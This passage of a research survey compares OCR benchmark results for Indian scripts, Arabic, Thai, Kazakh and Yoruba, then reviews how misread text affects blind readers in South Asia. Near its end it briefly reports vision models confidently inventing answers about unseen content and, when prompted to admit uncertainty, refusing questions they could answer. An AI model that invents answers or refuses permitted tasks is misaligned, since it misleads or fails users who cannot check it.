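| Telugu | 7.2 | 16.9 | 89.4 | 70.1 |
| Gujarati | 7.6 | – | – | 68.0 |
| Odia | 18.6 | 25.6 | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Malayalam | 30.6 | 36.4 | 89.8 | 78.5 |

Comparisons within a row are the most reliable, because every system read the same pages. On the Hindi pages, GPT-4o's output needed six times as many corrections as Gemini's. Nanonets-OCR2-3B was usable for Hindi, Marathi and Bengali but almost useless for the other six languages tested.

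Comparisons between languages are weaker because each language was tested on different books. Gemini did better on five other languages, including Marathi, than on Hindi. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, but its books may simply have been easier to read. The pages and their transcriptions are public, so models may have been trained on them. Newer models than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are also now available.

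Gemini made far more errors on Malayalam than on Hindi, scoring 60 against 16 when Faraz and colleagues counted whole words. The script itself is probably not the reason. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (P, Shah and Arora, 2026) describes a model that read 98.9% of printed Malayalam words correctly, its best result in any of twelve Indian languages. The Wikisource pages may be unusually difficult, because Kerala simplified its printed script in 1971 and older books contain joined shapes that newer ones lack. Some transcriptions may also not match their pages.

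P and colleagues gave their model images of single words, so it did not have to find the text on a page or put the lines in order. The model read 93% to 99% of the printed words correctly, and 82% to 93% of the words on roadside signs in ten languages. The researchers used single words partly because there are very few public datasets of whole pages in Indian scripts. The existing data also needed cleaning, as the Gujarati set of signs included several images of Hindi, wrong transcriptions and images with no visible text.

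*Zero-shot OCR Accuracy of Low-Resourced Languages* (Jayatilleke and de Silva, 2025) tested five engines on 7,000 lines of Tamil text from film subtitles, rendered in black on white in six fonts.

| Engine | CER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Document AI | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Tesseract | 7.8% | 61.5% |
| EasyOCR | 11.7% | 28.8% |
| Surya | 13.9% | 65.0% |

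The two Google services recognised nearly every character but still got about one word in eight wrong, which Jayatilleke and de Silva attribute to problems with spacing and word formation. Leaving out one space is one character error but two word errors, because the merged word matches neither of the original words. The missing space would hardly bother a human reader, but a search for either word could fail.

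Surya did worse on these clean lines than on Krutrim's scanned Tamil books, where its word score was 26. The measures differ slightly, and the researchers may have used different versions of Surya. Even so, rendered text is evidently not always easier to recognize than real pages. An engine trained on whole pages of book type may do badly on single lines in decorative fonts.

### Handwriting

Every system that researchers have tested on both printed and handwritten Hindi did worse on handwriting. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that Google's OCR read 73.3% of the words on 100 handwritten pages, 14 percentage points less than on their printed pages.

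*DohaScript*, a study led by a different Singh (Singh, Prakash and Lone, 2026), asked 531 people to copy out the same six Hindi couplets. The best system, from the Indian company Sarvam, had a character error rate (CER) of 13.8% and a word error rate of 27.2%. Tesseract's CER was 100% with its default settings and 59.4% with the best settings the researchers tried. TrOCR, a model trained on English handwriting, mostly failed to produce any Devanagari.

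They also used an image generator to make 60 handwritten pages of the same couplets. Sarvam's CER on these was 6.5%, less than half its rate on the real pages. This compares artificial and real images more fairly than the test of Hindi sentences against Sanskrit scans, because the text is identical. But the couplets are famous, and Indian children learn them at school. They may have appeared many times in a model's training data, which could let it fill in illegible words, so its error rate on unfamiliar text, such as a personal letter, could be higher.

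*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) tested six systems on 2,465 lines of handwritten Urdu by 336 writers.

| System | CER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.6% | 52.3% |
| UTRNet-Large, trained on printed Urdu | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 95.0% |
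| Tesseract | 72.2% | 117.9% |

Even the best system got more than a third of the words wrong. For five of the lines, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no transcription, only a message in English that it could not read the writing. Yaqoob and colleagues looked at those lines and judged them unusually hard even for a fluent reader. InternVL3.5-8B, which they left out of the ranking, produced fluent Urdu unrelated to the image.

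The test may be unfair to some of the weaker systems. Yaqoob and colleagues ran Tesseract in a mode meant for full pages and used compressed versions of the two Qwen models. They included no engine trained on Urdu handwriting, though such an engine would probably have done better. Good results on one kind of Urdu document may also not carry over to another. *From Press to Pixels* (2025) notes that models trained on Urdu books can fail on newspapers, which have crowded columns and poor print.

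The worst results come from Bengali land records. *KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 handwritten records from one district of Bangladesh. The records give each owner's share in a traditional system of fractions in which 16 *ana* make a whole plot. Unicode includes the signs for *ana*, but few fonts do. On 95 small images of these fractions, the models' character error rates ranged from 77% to 97%. On full pages, the best model scored 26 out of 100 for extracting the rows of the table.

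GPT-4o mini wrote Western digits instead of Bengali ones on 97 of the 107 records. The scoring counted these as wrong even when the number was right, so it may understate the model's accuracy. All the records follow one printed form, and several of the models were small or old. Still, Setiawan and colleagues measured error rates of only 3% to 7% on a printed Bengali dictionary from 1828, though an owner checking a land title would learn little from that figure.

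### Pages that mix scripts

Many Indian forms, bills and shop signs combine Hindi with English, but there is little evidence on how well OCR reads them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Hindi alone and observed that it could read some English words but became less accurate on lines containing both languages. They gave an example but no error rate.

Systems that use a separate recogniser for each script need a way to choose the right one. *PLATTER* (2025), a system for handwriting in ten Indian languages, requires the user to name the language, and the paper leaves pages with several scripts to future work. *Bharat Scene Text* (2025) describes a system that identifies the script on street signs automatically. The system confused Gujarati with Devanagari and Bengali with Assamese, and it made mistakes where two scripts appeared together because it treated each piece of text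 as having only one script.

A general vision-language model needs no separate step to choose a script, so it may handle pages that mix scripts better. None of these researchers tested this.

### Is Hindi missing or unevenly served?

OCR now covers Hindi. In the GlotOCR results, seven leading models produced Devanagari text for at least 98% of the Devanagari images, and most of them transcribed more than half of the sentences accurately. Accuracy for Hindi readers now depends mainly on the tool and the document. Gemini made few mistakes on the Wikisource pages that GPT-4o read badly, and Google's OCR was less accurate on handwriting than on print.

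Google's models also read Indian scripts better than OpenAI's in these tests. Gemini models beat GPT models on Singh's scans, in all ten of Krutrim's languages, and on rendered Devanagari, Tamil and Telugu, though the researchers did not always compare models of the same age or price.

Speakers of other Indian languages have fewer tools to choose from. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, olmOCR-2 accurately transcribed 71.5% of the Devanagari sentences, but only 4% of the Tamil and none of the Telugu. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) aimed to test only models whose makers claimed to support the language, and found several for Hindi but "very few" for Telugu.

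A model that reads Hindi accurately may not do as well on other languages written in Devanagari, the script Hindi uses. The Hindi model that Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained read at least 85% of printed Hindi words correctly, but only 37% of the words on 150 Marathi pages. P and colleagues describe their model as supporting more than 20 languages. They count Maithili, Dogri, Bodo and Konkani because these are written in Devanagari, but the twelve languages they tested did not include any of those four.

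## Controlled tests on Arabic, Thai, Kazakh and Yoruba

A model trained on Hindi can misread much of a Marathi page, even though both languages use Devanagari. Tests on Kazakh and Yoruba have found the same problem in the Arabic and Latin scripts, which have many more users. The test of 158 scripts used only sentences rendered in fonts, but tests on one language can also include handwriting, old books and slides.

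### Arabic

*KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,809 Arabic samples for nine tasks, from reading text to turning charts into data. Its text recognition test uses 3,760 images, mostly from existing collections of print, handwriting, manuscripts and street signs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest character error rate (CER), at 13%. The rate was 20% for AIN-7B, an Arabic model built by some of the same researchers, 31% for GPT-4o, 54% for Tesseract and 58% for EasyOCR.

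These averages cover very different kinds of image. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran two systems on the same 3,760 images and reported the CER for each of thirteen collections. The table shows six of them.

| Images | Number | Tesseract | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print | 50 | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Presentation slides | 500 | 18.2% | 38.8% |
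| Handwriting | 200 | 63.9% | 34.7% |
| Street scenes | 800 | 71.5% | 41.2% |
| Historical manuscripts | 200 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Handwritten paragraphs | 200 | 412.1% | 407.6% |
| All thirteen collections | 3,760 | 40.2% | 38.7% |

The two systems almost tie overall, but Tesseract is much better on slides and Qwen is much better on handwriting. The handwritten paragraphs probably have faulty reference text. Both systems wrote four times too much on these 200 images, which is unlikely for two unrelated systems, so the reference may cover only part of each paragraph. Farazi and colleagues also tested a combination in which Qwen corrected Tesseract's output, and its overall CER fell from 32.7% to 17.8% when they left the paragraphs out.

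Heakl and colleagues had reported a CER of 120% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these images, about three times what Farazi and colleagues measured. Farazi and colleagues removed vowel marks before scoring, but this explains only about 7 points of the 81-point gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in prompts, output limits and averaging. Tesseract was much more accurate than Qwen in Heakl and colleagues' study and slightly less accurate in Farazi and colleagues' study.

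A total score can hide how a system handles Arabic vowel marks. Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels, but can add them as small marks that distinguish, for example, كَتَبَ (*kataba*, "he wrote") from كُتُب (*kutub*, "books"). On 1,334 manuscript lines, counting the marks raised Qwen's CER from 70.4% to 86.7%, but Tesseract's only from 69.2% to 69.6%. Tesseract rarely writes the marks, and each omission counts as an error, so its small increase implies that the manuscripts contain few marks and that Qwen added many that were not there. In a fully marked text, such as the Quran or a children's reader, Tesseract would omit nearly all the marks, and a score that ignores them would not count those omissions.

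Wrong words can also be hard to spot when they are real words. On scans of printed Arabic books, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the words vision-language models substituted were more often real words than those a classical engine substituted.

Heakl and colleagues also tested how well models converted 33 PDFs into structured text, and describe the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as only 65% accurate. That figure averages a text score (76) and a table-structure score (56), so it does not mean the model misread a third of the text. Some of the reference text was also wrong. *Baseer* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2025) found that it left out page numbers and small print and included passages that were not in the documents. One reference contained the English words "You're right - let me write it exactly as it appears", evidently left behind by a chatbot, although Heakl and colleagues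 had reported that native speakers validated every sample.

Hennara and colleagues corrected the references and built a new test of 400 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a word error rate of 37%, Microsoft's Azure 44% and GPT-5 86%. Their own model, Baseer, had the lowest, at 25%, but its character error rate was 53%, about twice Azure's. The character error rate is normally lower than the word error rate. Long strings of characters without spaces could make it higher, but the paper does not explain the result.

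*MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Arabic and 16 other languages. The researchers collected 850 digital documents, printed them or showed them on a screen, and photographed each one three times. The scores below are out of 100 and combine text, tables and formulas.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
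| dots.mocr | 87.4 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4 | 82.1 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| GLM-OCR | 84.5 | 69.2 | 21.7 | 27.4 |

Gemini read Arabic almost as well as English, while Claude and GPT-5.2 scored 13 to 15 points lower in Arabic than in English. GLM-OCR did better than both in English but was almost useless in Arabic. The documents differ between languages, so small gaps between languages may mean nothing. The researchers prepared the reference text by correcting drafts from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and an earlier version of dots.mocr, which may have helped those two.

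Some models scored much lower on photographs than on digital documents. Across all 17 languages, GPT-5.2 fell from 85.6 on digital documents to 63.0 on photographs, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 90.4 to 85.1. Someone who photographs a letter with a phone would notice a bigger difference between the two models than someone who uploads a PDF.

Old manuscripts remain difficult even for Google's models. In *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval scientific manuscripts in Arabic, Gemini 3 Flash had a character error rate of about 17% and a word error rate of 62%. CHURRO, a model trained on historical documents in 46 languages, including Arabic, had a character error rate of at least 70%.

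### Thai

Thai puts no spaces between words and stacks vowel signs and tone marks above its letters. Many modern fonts leave out the small loops, or "heads", of traditional letters. Without its loops, the letter น (*n*) looks like a Latin *u*.

*ThaiOCRBench* (Nonesung, Jaknamon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,808 images across 13 tasks. The images include photographs taken in public places, published and licensed documents, and artificial identity cards made to avoid using real people's data. The table gives scores out of 100 for six tasks. The first three models are available only as commercial services, but anyone can download the last two.

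| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a full page | 89.7 | 61.0 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 16.7 |
| Text recognition | 91.0 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 74.9 | 6.9 |
| Handwriting | 71.4 | 48.9 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 15.8 |
| Finding and reading small text | 49.9 | 25.4 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 7.3 |
| Converting charts to data | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
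| Identifying the type of document | 94.3 | 97.3 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 77.7 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 35.6 |

Handwriting and small text caused the most trouble. Identifying the type of document was easy because the models only had to choose from seven options.

InternVL3 scores well on Thai charts but very poorly on Thai text. Nonesung and colleagues explain that the chart score mainly measures whether the output has the right structure and hardly penalises wrong letters, so a chart with the correct number of bars and unreadable labels can score well. The chart score also raises InternVL3's average across all the tasks, although a Thai reader could do little with its output.

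Gemini led in 11 of the 13 tasks, which fits the researchers' conclusion that commercial models beat open ones. But the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4 and read full pages better than both Claude and GPT-4o. The classical engines Tesseract and EasyOCR matched GPT-4o on full pages, with scores of about 61, but scored only 7 and 12 on handwriting. Model size was a poor predictor of performance in Thai. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), averaged 43.4, well above InternVL3 with 78 billion.

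The output of two models with similar scores may also need different kinds of correction. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma 3 27B scored 55.3 and 60.8. On the full pages, Qwen added about 597,000 extra characters, three times as many as it got right. Gemma added only 56,000 but left out 61,000, more than twice as many as Qwen left out. An editor can delete extra text fairly quickly but has to look up missing text on the page.

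As with the multilingual test, some of the models helped write the answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Azure drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators then selected, corrected or rewrote them. The score for full pages, handwriting and small text is an average of four measures, most of which usually compare words. In a language written without spaces between words, these measures depend on how a program divides the text into words.

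Thai is still better supported than some neighbouring languages. *SEA-Vision* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,234 real pages in 11 languages used in South-East Asia, including Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. Error rates were three to five times as high in the region's low-resource scripts as in its well-supported ones.

### Kazakh in three scripts

Kazakh can be written in Cyrillic, Latin or Arabic letters, so researchers can compare scripts within one language. For *KazakhOCR*, Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) generated 7,219 images of Kazakh text in the three scripts, with varied fonts, colours, blur and tilt. They tested Tesseract and three fairly small vision-language models on 200 images per script. Each cell below gives the CER, then the word error rate.

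| System | Cyrillic | Latin | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 4.3% / 30.3% | 11.4% / 51.6% | 15.0% / 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.3% / 13.4% | 26.4% / 57.4% | 35.5% / 90.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 18.2% / 49.8% | 21.6% / 66.3% | 37.3% / 90.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% / 42.9% | 31.0% / 79.2% | 72.5% / 103.0% |

Every system had its lowest CER for Kazakh in Cyrillic, the main script in Kazakhstan. In Arabic letters, the three newer models got nearly every word wrong. Engines generally read the Latin script best, yet Qwen's CER for Kazakh was five times as high in Latin letters as in Cyrillic. The Latin and Cyrillic results are fairly comparable because both texts came from the Kazakh Wikipedia. But a program transliterated the Latin text, so its spelling may differ from what people actually write. The Arabic-script text came from another source, so comparisons with it are less exact.

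Tesseract, the oldest design in the test, had the lowest CER in all three scripts. Gagnier and colleagues conclude that the newer models cannot match it. Their word error rates complicate this for Cyrillic, where Tesseract got more than twice as many words wrong as Qwen. If errors fell at random, a CER of 4.3% would spoil about 30% of eight-letter words, since

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁸ ≈ 0.30

That is almost exactly Tesseract's word error rate. Qwen's character error rate would affect about 35% of words if its errors were spread evenly, but its word error rate was only 13.4%, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer words. Someone searching a Cyrillic archive would find more with Qwen. Tesseract's scattered errors might come from confusing Kazakh letters such as қ with Russian ones such as к, though the researchers did not sort errors by letter.

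When asked to name the language, none of the three vision-language models recognised Kazakh in Arabic letters more than 1.1% of the time, and they usually called it Arabic, Persian or Kurdish. A check for output in the wrong script would not catch a page of Kazakh that came out as Persian, because both are written in Arabic letters.

Gagnier and colleagues suggest that when a model misidentifies the language, it may fill in words and letters from the wrong language. They did not test this, and their results for the Latin script show that identifying a language and reading it are separate abilities. Qwen identified 99.4% of the Latin-script images as Kazakh and Llama only 31.1%, but Llama had the lower character error rate.

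Darmm, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, later released an OCR model specially trained on printed Kazakh. It covers only Cyrillic, so it may not help the readers who need it most.

### Yoruba tone marks and underdots

More than 40 million people in Nigeria, Benin and neighbouring countries speak Yoruba. It is written in Latin letters, but a dot below e, o or s (ẹ, ọ, ṣ) indicates a different sound. An acute accent marks a high tone and a grave accent a low one, while a mid tone usually has no mark. Google's Cloud Vision passes Yoruba to its general Latin recogniser, so it matters whether a recogniser of this kind keeps the dots and accents.

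The words *igbá* ("calabash") and *ìgbà* ("time" or "season") differ only in their accents. Without accents, both become *igba*, which is itself the word for "two hundred". Oyerinde, Oyedele and Oyedele, in *Yorùbá OCR*, use this set of words to argue that CER is a bad measure for Yoruba, and propose a diacritic error rate (DER). A program extracts the accents and underdots from the correct text and from the output, counts the edits that separate the two sequences of marks, and divides by the number of marks in the correct text:

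DER = edits between the two sequences of marks / marks in the correct text

Suppose the page has *igbá*, and the computer stores *á* as one code point:

| Output | Meaning | CER | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| igba | two hundred | 25% | 100% |
| ìgbà | time, season | 50% | 200% |
| ikbá | none | 25% | 0% |

The first and third outputs have the same CER. A Yoruba speaker would see at once that *ikbá* is a mistake, but *igba* is a real word, so they could tell it is wrong only from the rest of the sentence. DER separates the two cases, but it does not record which letter carries a mark. If an engine moved the accent in *igbà* ("rope") from the last vowel to the first, the DER would be zero.

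Such losses would affect most words on a Yoruba page. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a count of about a million Yoruba words, 85% of which carried marks. An engine that read every letter correctly but dropped every mark would get 85% of those words wrong. Once the marks are removed, 32% of the distinct spellings could stand for two or more words. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives five words that would all become *ede*, including *èdè* ("language") and *edé* ("crayfish").

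Oyerinde and colleagues tested text recognition engines on 326 printed lines from a series of Yoruba school readers. Two of the people who wrote the readers also worked on the study.

| System | CER | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, English | 120.4% | 95.9% |
| Tesseract, Yoruba | 124.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 253.5% | 152.2% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 543.3% | 227.3% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, trained on Yoruba | 96.5% | 77.6% |

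Tesseract's English model did little better than an engine that wrote no marks, which would have a DER of exactly 100%. Tesseract's Yoruba model kept a few more marks. The best system had a DER of 77.6% and transcribed only 23 of the 326 lines perfectly.

These figures are weak evidence of how many marks a working engine loses, because the systems also got the letters wrong. A CER above 100% is implausible for Tesseract on clean print in Latin letters. The researchers ran it on images of single lines with its default settings, which expect a full page. The result for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is also strange, because they had used the same model to draft the reference text, and drafts several times too long would have been of little use to the people correcting them. The set-up may therefore have caused many of the errors, and a reliable DER for Yoruba print still seems to be missing.

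The idea behind DER has better support. Fluent speakers on the team rated how well the transcriptions of 50 lines preserved the meaning, and their ratings correlated more strongly with DER (−0.78) than with CER (−0.61). However, the raters had designed DER, so an independent check would be more convincing.

Results on Vietnamese suggest that the marks are not inherently too difficult. Vietnamese also uses Latin letters with tone marks and underdots, sometimes two on one vowel, as in ệ. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on Vietnamese than on English in the tests by Li and colleagues. The tests did not score the marks separately, but a model that dropped most of them would probably have scored lower.

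A difference in training text could explain the contrast. Orife (2018) notes in *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* that people type the vast majority of Yoruba on computers without any marks. A vision-language model trained on such text may give *igba* the highest probability even when the page clearly shows *igbá*. If researchers make a benchmark's test images from ordinary Yoruba websites, the images will also contain few marks, so an engine that cannot read marks may still get an excellent score.

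### Output limits, rendered pages and old models

Some apparent failures to read a language come from the test settings. Farazi and colleagues first limited Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 512 output tokens per page on 996 rendered pages of Arabic, and measured a character error rate (CER) of 36.3%. The limit had cut off the model's output on the longer pages. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the CER fell to 3.8%, slightly better than Tesseract's 4.7%.

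On 200 handwritten essays by Arab schoolchildren, the same model got stuck repeating text in 28% of its outputs, which raised its character error rate (CER) to 199%. The researchers reran those pages with a rule against repeating any sequence of four tokens, and the overall CER dropped to 66.6%. The rule changed the software around the model, not the model itself, so an app with the wrong settings would give its users worse results than the model can produce.

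Rendered pages, by contrast, make engines look more accurate than they are on scanned books. Farazi and colleagues also tested 199 pages from old printed books in the Qatar National Library. The library had not published these pages, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Qwen's CER was 20.1% and Tesseract's 33.1%, five to seven times their rates on the rendered pages. The Kazakh results come entirely from rendered images, so engines could make many more errors on scans of Kazakh books.

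New models also replace old ones faster than researchers can test them. In September 2026 the developer of a new Arabic model announced in *amad-vlm7* (2026) that the model had the best known score on the text-recognition images from KITAB-Bench. The announcement compares it with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which were both more than 18 months old. Gagnier and colleagues tested no commercial models on Kazakh, and chose three small open ones to save computing costs. Those three read Kazakh badly in Arabic letters, but we cannot infer from this how well the best current models do.

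*MORE* (2026) addresses the shortage of real pages with a benchmark of documents in 149 languages. It notes that developers claim support for hundreds of languages, but that most of these claims cannot be checked without correct transcriptions.

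## What happens to users when their language is missing or misread

Tests measure how many characters an engine gets wrong, but not how those errors affect the person who needed the text. The evidence of these effects comes from forum posts, interviews, small surveys and a court case, and is much weaker than the test results.

### Bengali text that came out as Hindi

The Windows Snipping Tool takes screenshots and can extract the text in them. In January 2026, a user reported on Microsoft's support forum that after a Windows 11 update the tool turned Bangla, also called Bengali, into Hindi (Abdul Wahab, 2026, *Why Bangla text converts to Hindi in Snipping tools Text Extract*). Within five hours, a moderator suggested installing the Bengali OCR pack, updating the tool and checking Windows for damaged files. The thread ends without a report of whether any of this worked.

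A missing language pack is a plausible cause. If Windows had only a Hindi recogniser, it would have matched the Bengali letters to the nearest Devanagari shapes. But the update could also have introduced a fault, and nobody in the thread established the cause. A single report shows that this failure happens in ordinary software, but not how often.

Wahab could see the mistake because Bengali and Devanagari letters look different. *Text Extractor*, Microsoft's guide to a similar Windows tool, tells users to proofread the output and explains that the tool chooses its default language from their keyboard settings. Someone who reads Bengali but types in another language may therefore get the wrong recogniser by default.

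A blind user cannot check the recognized text against the screen. If an engine misread Bengali as Devanagari, a screen reader would probably speak nonsense or switch to a Hindi voice, so the listener would know that something had failed but not what the text said. Smaller mistakes could be more dangerous. The Bengali digit ৪ means four but looks like a Western 8. If an engine read it as 8 on a medicine label, a blind listener would hear "eight tablets" and have no reason to doubt it. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have documented how much blind people rely on such readings.

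### Blind and low-vision readers

*Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (India, Robinson, et al., 2025) followed seven users of camera apps in India for a week and then interviewed them. The study was about object recognition, but in daily life the participants used the apps mainly to read text, such as medicine labels. One man who had lost money to cheats used an app to read his shopping receipts.

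Participants often could not tell why an app had failed. They submitted 33 screenshots from failed tasks, and 19 had problems such as poor light or an object partly out of the frame. No participant reported noticing these problems. A blind person who gets gibberish from a Hindi letter may likewise be unable to tell whether the app cannot read Hindi or the letter was out of the frame.

All seven participants spoke English and had university degrees and full-time jobs. The researchers also invited people who spoke only Hindi, but none took part, so the study does not include the people whom a missing language would affect most. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was relatively privileged.

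In *Accessibility evaluation of major assistive mobile applications available for the visually impaired*, Bhagat, Joshi and colleagues (2024) had blind and low-vision people in India test four reading apps: Seeing AI, Envision, Supersense and Google's Lookout. Accuracy on a printed paragraph ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on the app and the light. Only Lookout read Hindi well. The paper is inconsistent about Envision. Its summary says that only one app could read Hindi, but its detailed notes say that Envision's Android version could too, with moderate accuracy.

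Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the lack of OCR engines restricts these apps to English speakers, and that people who speak regional languages do not use them. This is plausible, but they did not measure who uses the apps. The apps have also improved. Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings* listed 35 languages for Lookout by April 2026, including Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, but still not Urdu, Punjabi, Malayalam or Odia. Like other such lists, it gives no error rates.

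Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) reported a larger survey, about AI chatbots, in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. Of the 106 visually impaired people they questioned, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it. From a list of problems, participants rated false information the worst and language difficulties second. One complained that the AI "does not speak my language", and others had trouble with handwriting in several languages. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked their questions in English. People who know no English could hardly have taken part, so the survey probably understates the language problem.

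The researchers also tested AI models on 500 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. They machine-translated the questions and answers into 34 other languages but left the photographs unchanged. MiniCPM-V-2.6's accuracy fell from 72% in English to 31% in the other languages, while Qwen2-VL, which did best in the other languages, fell from 62% to 45%. One model correctly answered "dog years" when asked in English for the title of a book, but replied that the question could not be answered when it was asked in Greek.

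The model could evidently read the cover, so it failed at handling a question in Greek. The test therefore measures whether a Greek speaker can get help with a photograph, not whether the model can read Greek print. It probably also exaggerates the gap, because models often replied in English, which the scoring would usually have counted as wrong even if the answer was right. Reviewers also found mistakes in 257 of the 1,540 translations they checked, including brand names such as Diet Coke that the translation program had turned into ordinary words.

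Another part of the study is more worrying for people who cannot check an answer. The researchers asked seven models about things that a video did not show. One model answered "Amazon" to the question "What does this parcel say?", when the right answer was that the video did not contain enough information. The models handled only 8% to 18% of such questions correctly, even though all the questions were in English. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped some, but others then refused questions they could have answered. These were fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

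### What Bengali, Hindi and Urdu speakers report

The best evidence from people who would rather not use English comes from a project run by the campaign group Whose Knowledge? called Accessibility, Language and Tech for the People. Its members write in The Wire's *Accessible Futures, Unequal Present* that visually impaired researchers led surveys, interviews and focus groups in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Nearly 160 visually impaired people took part in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

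In Pakistan, more than half of the survey's respondents preferred Urdu, but 89% constantly switched between Urdu and English. In the Indian state of West Bengal, 56% said they could not use the internet in Bengali alone. In Bangladesh, only 6% could get all the content they wanted in Bengali. These percentages come from small groups. If the participants were spread evenly across the three countries, about 50 were in Bangladesh, and 6% of them would be three people. The project's members also campaign for change, and they do not explain in the article how they found the participants.

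Taiba Khatun, a student of Bengali literature in Kolkata, nearly dropped out of her degree because she could not read the course materials. She then chose easier research topics because the Bengali sources for harder ones were not in a form she could use. Other participants paid people to record textbooks aloud, and some needed minutes to open an image or PDF that a sighted classmate could read in seconds.

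These harms are documented, though the evidence is the participants' own accounts. It is harder to tell how much of the harm comes from poor OCR, because the participants also described unlabeled buttons, screen readers that crashed on cheap phones, and apps that stopped working with screen readers after an update. But they also named scanned PDFs and image-only newspapers as obstacles, and a blind person can read these only with an OCR engine or another person's help. Many Bangladeshi participants said that Bengali PDFs did not read correctly. Old font encodings may have caused some of those failures, and a good OCR engine could bypass those encodings.

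### Could they use English, or another tool?

Many people whose language is poorly served switch to English, as the Pakistani survey found, but changing an app's language does not change the language of the documents they need to read. A Bengali speaker who is fluent in English still needs an engine that reads Bengali to understand a letter from a relative, and Khatun could not have studied Bengali literature from English books alone.

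A visually impaired writer describes the same problem in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. The writer could listen to textbooks in English but could not read Urdu novels without help. Higher education also required Urdu, so fluency in English was not enough.

People who know little English have fewer options. Varta's *How language barriers create a privileged hierarchy for India's disabled* (2026), by a researcher who worked on the project in Kolkata, describes the result as a hierarchy among disabled people. None of these studies measured how many blind people in South Asia know enough English to switch.

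Websites in other languages often still require some English. Screen readers can't read images or icons aloud, so web developers attach short written descriptions to them. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (Bhuiyan, Varvello and colleagues, 2025) examined these hidden descriptions and labels on 120,000 popular websites in 12 languages. Nearly 40% of the sites in Bangladesh and India had none in the local language, although most of their visible text was in it. On a Bangladeshi government site for teachers, more than 98% of the visible text was in Bengali, but only one of the 79 image descriptions was. The study did not cover OCR, but a blind visitor needs OCR to read Bengali words in an image that has no Bengali description.

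A stronger objection is that users can switch to another app, at least for more widely spoken languages. Google lists Bengali for Lookout, while Apple does not list it for reading text in photographs on the iPhone. Some general AI models also read Bengali well, including the old dictionary pages that Setiawan and colleagues used. Some of the people in the South Asian project may therefore have lacked a suitable phone, an internet connection or knowledge of the right app, rather than an engine that could read their language.

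One woman in India told the project's members that she had only a basic phone without a screen reader, while her blind brother had a smartphone and managed his own affairs. The members call for OCR that works without an internet connection, which the largest AI models cannot provide. Switching apps is unlikely to help Santali speakers, since all fourteen models tested by Kargaran and colleagues failed to produce the language's script.

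A sighted person can also retype the text, which is slow but reliable. Blind people can ask someone to read it to them, and participants in a study by India and colleagues often preferred to ask family or friends. Asking for help has drawbacks. Some participants were embarrassed to show their homes to strangers on Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Asking a relative to read a bank letter means sharing what is in it. The man who checked his receipts with an app did not do so in a family friend's shop, because it would have felt like "breaking someone's trust".

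### Identity checks and bank forms

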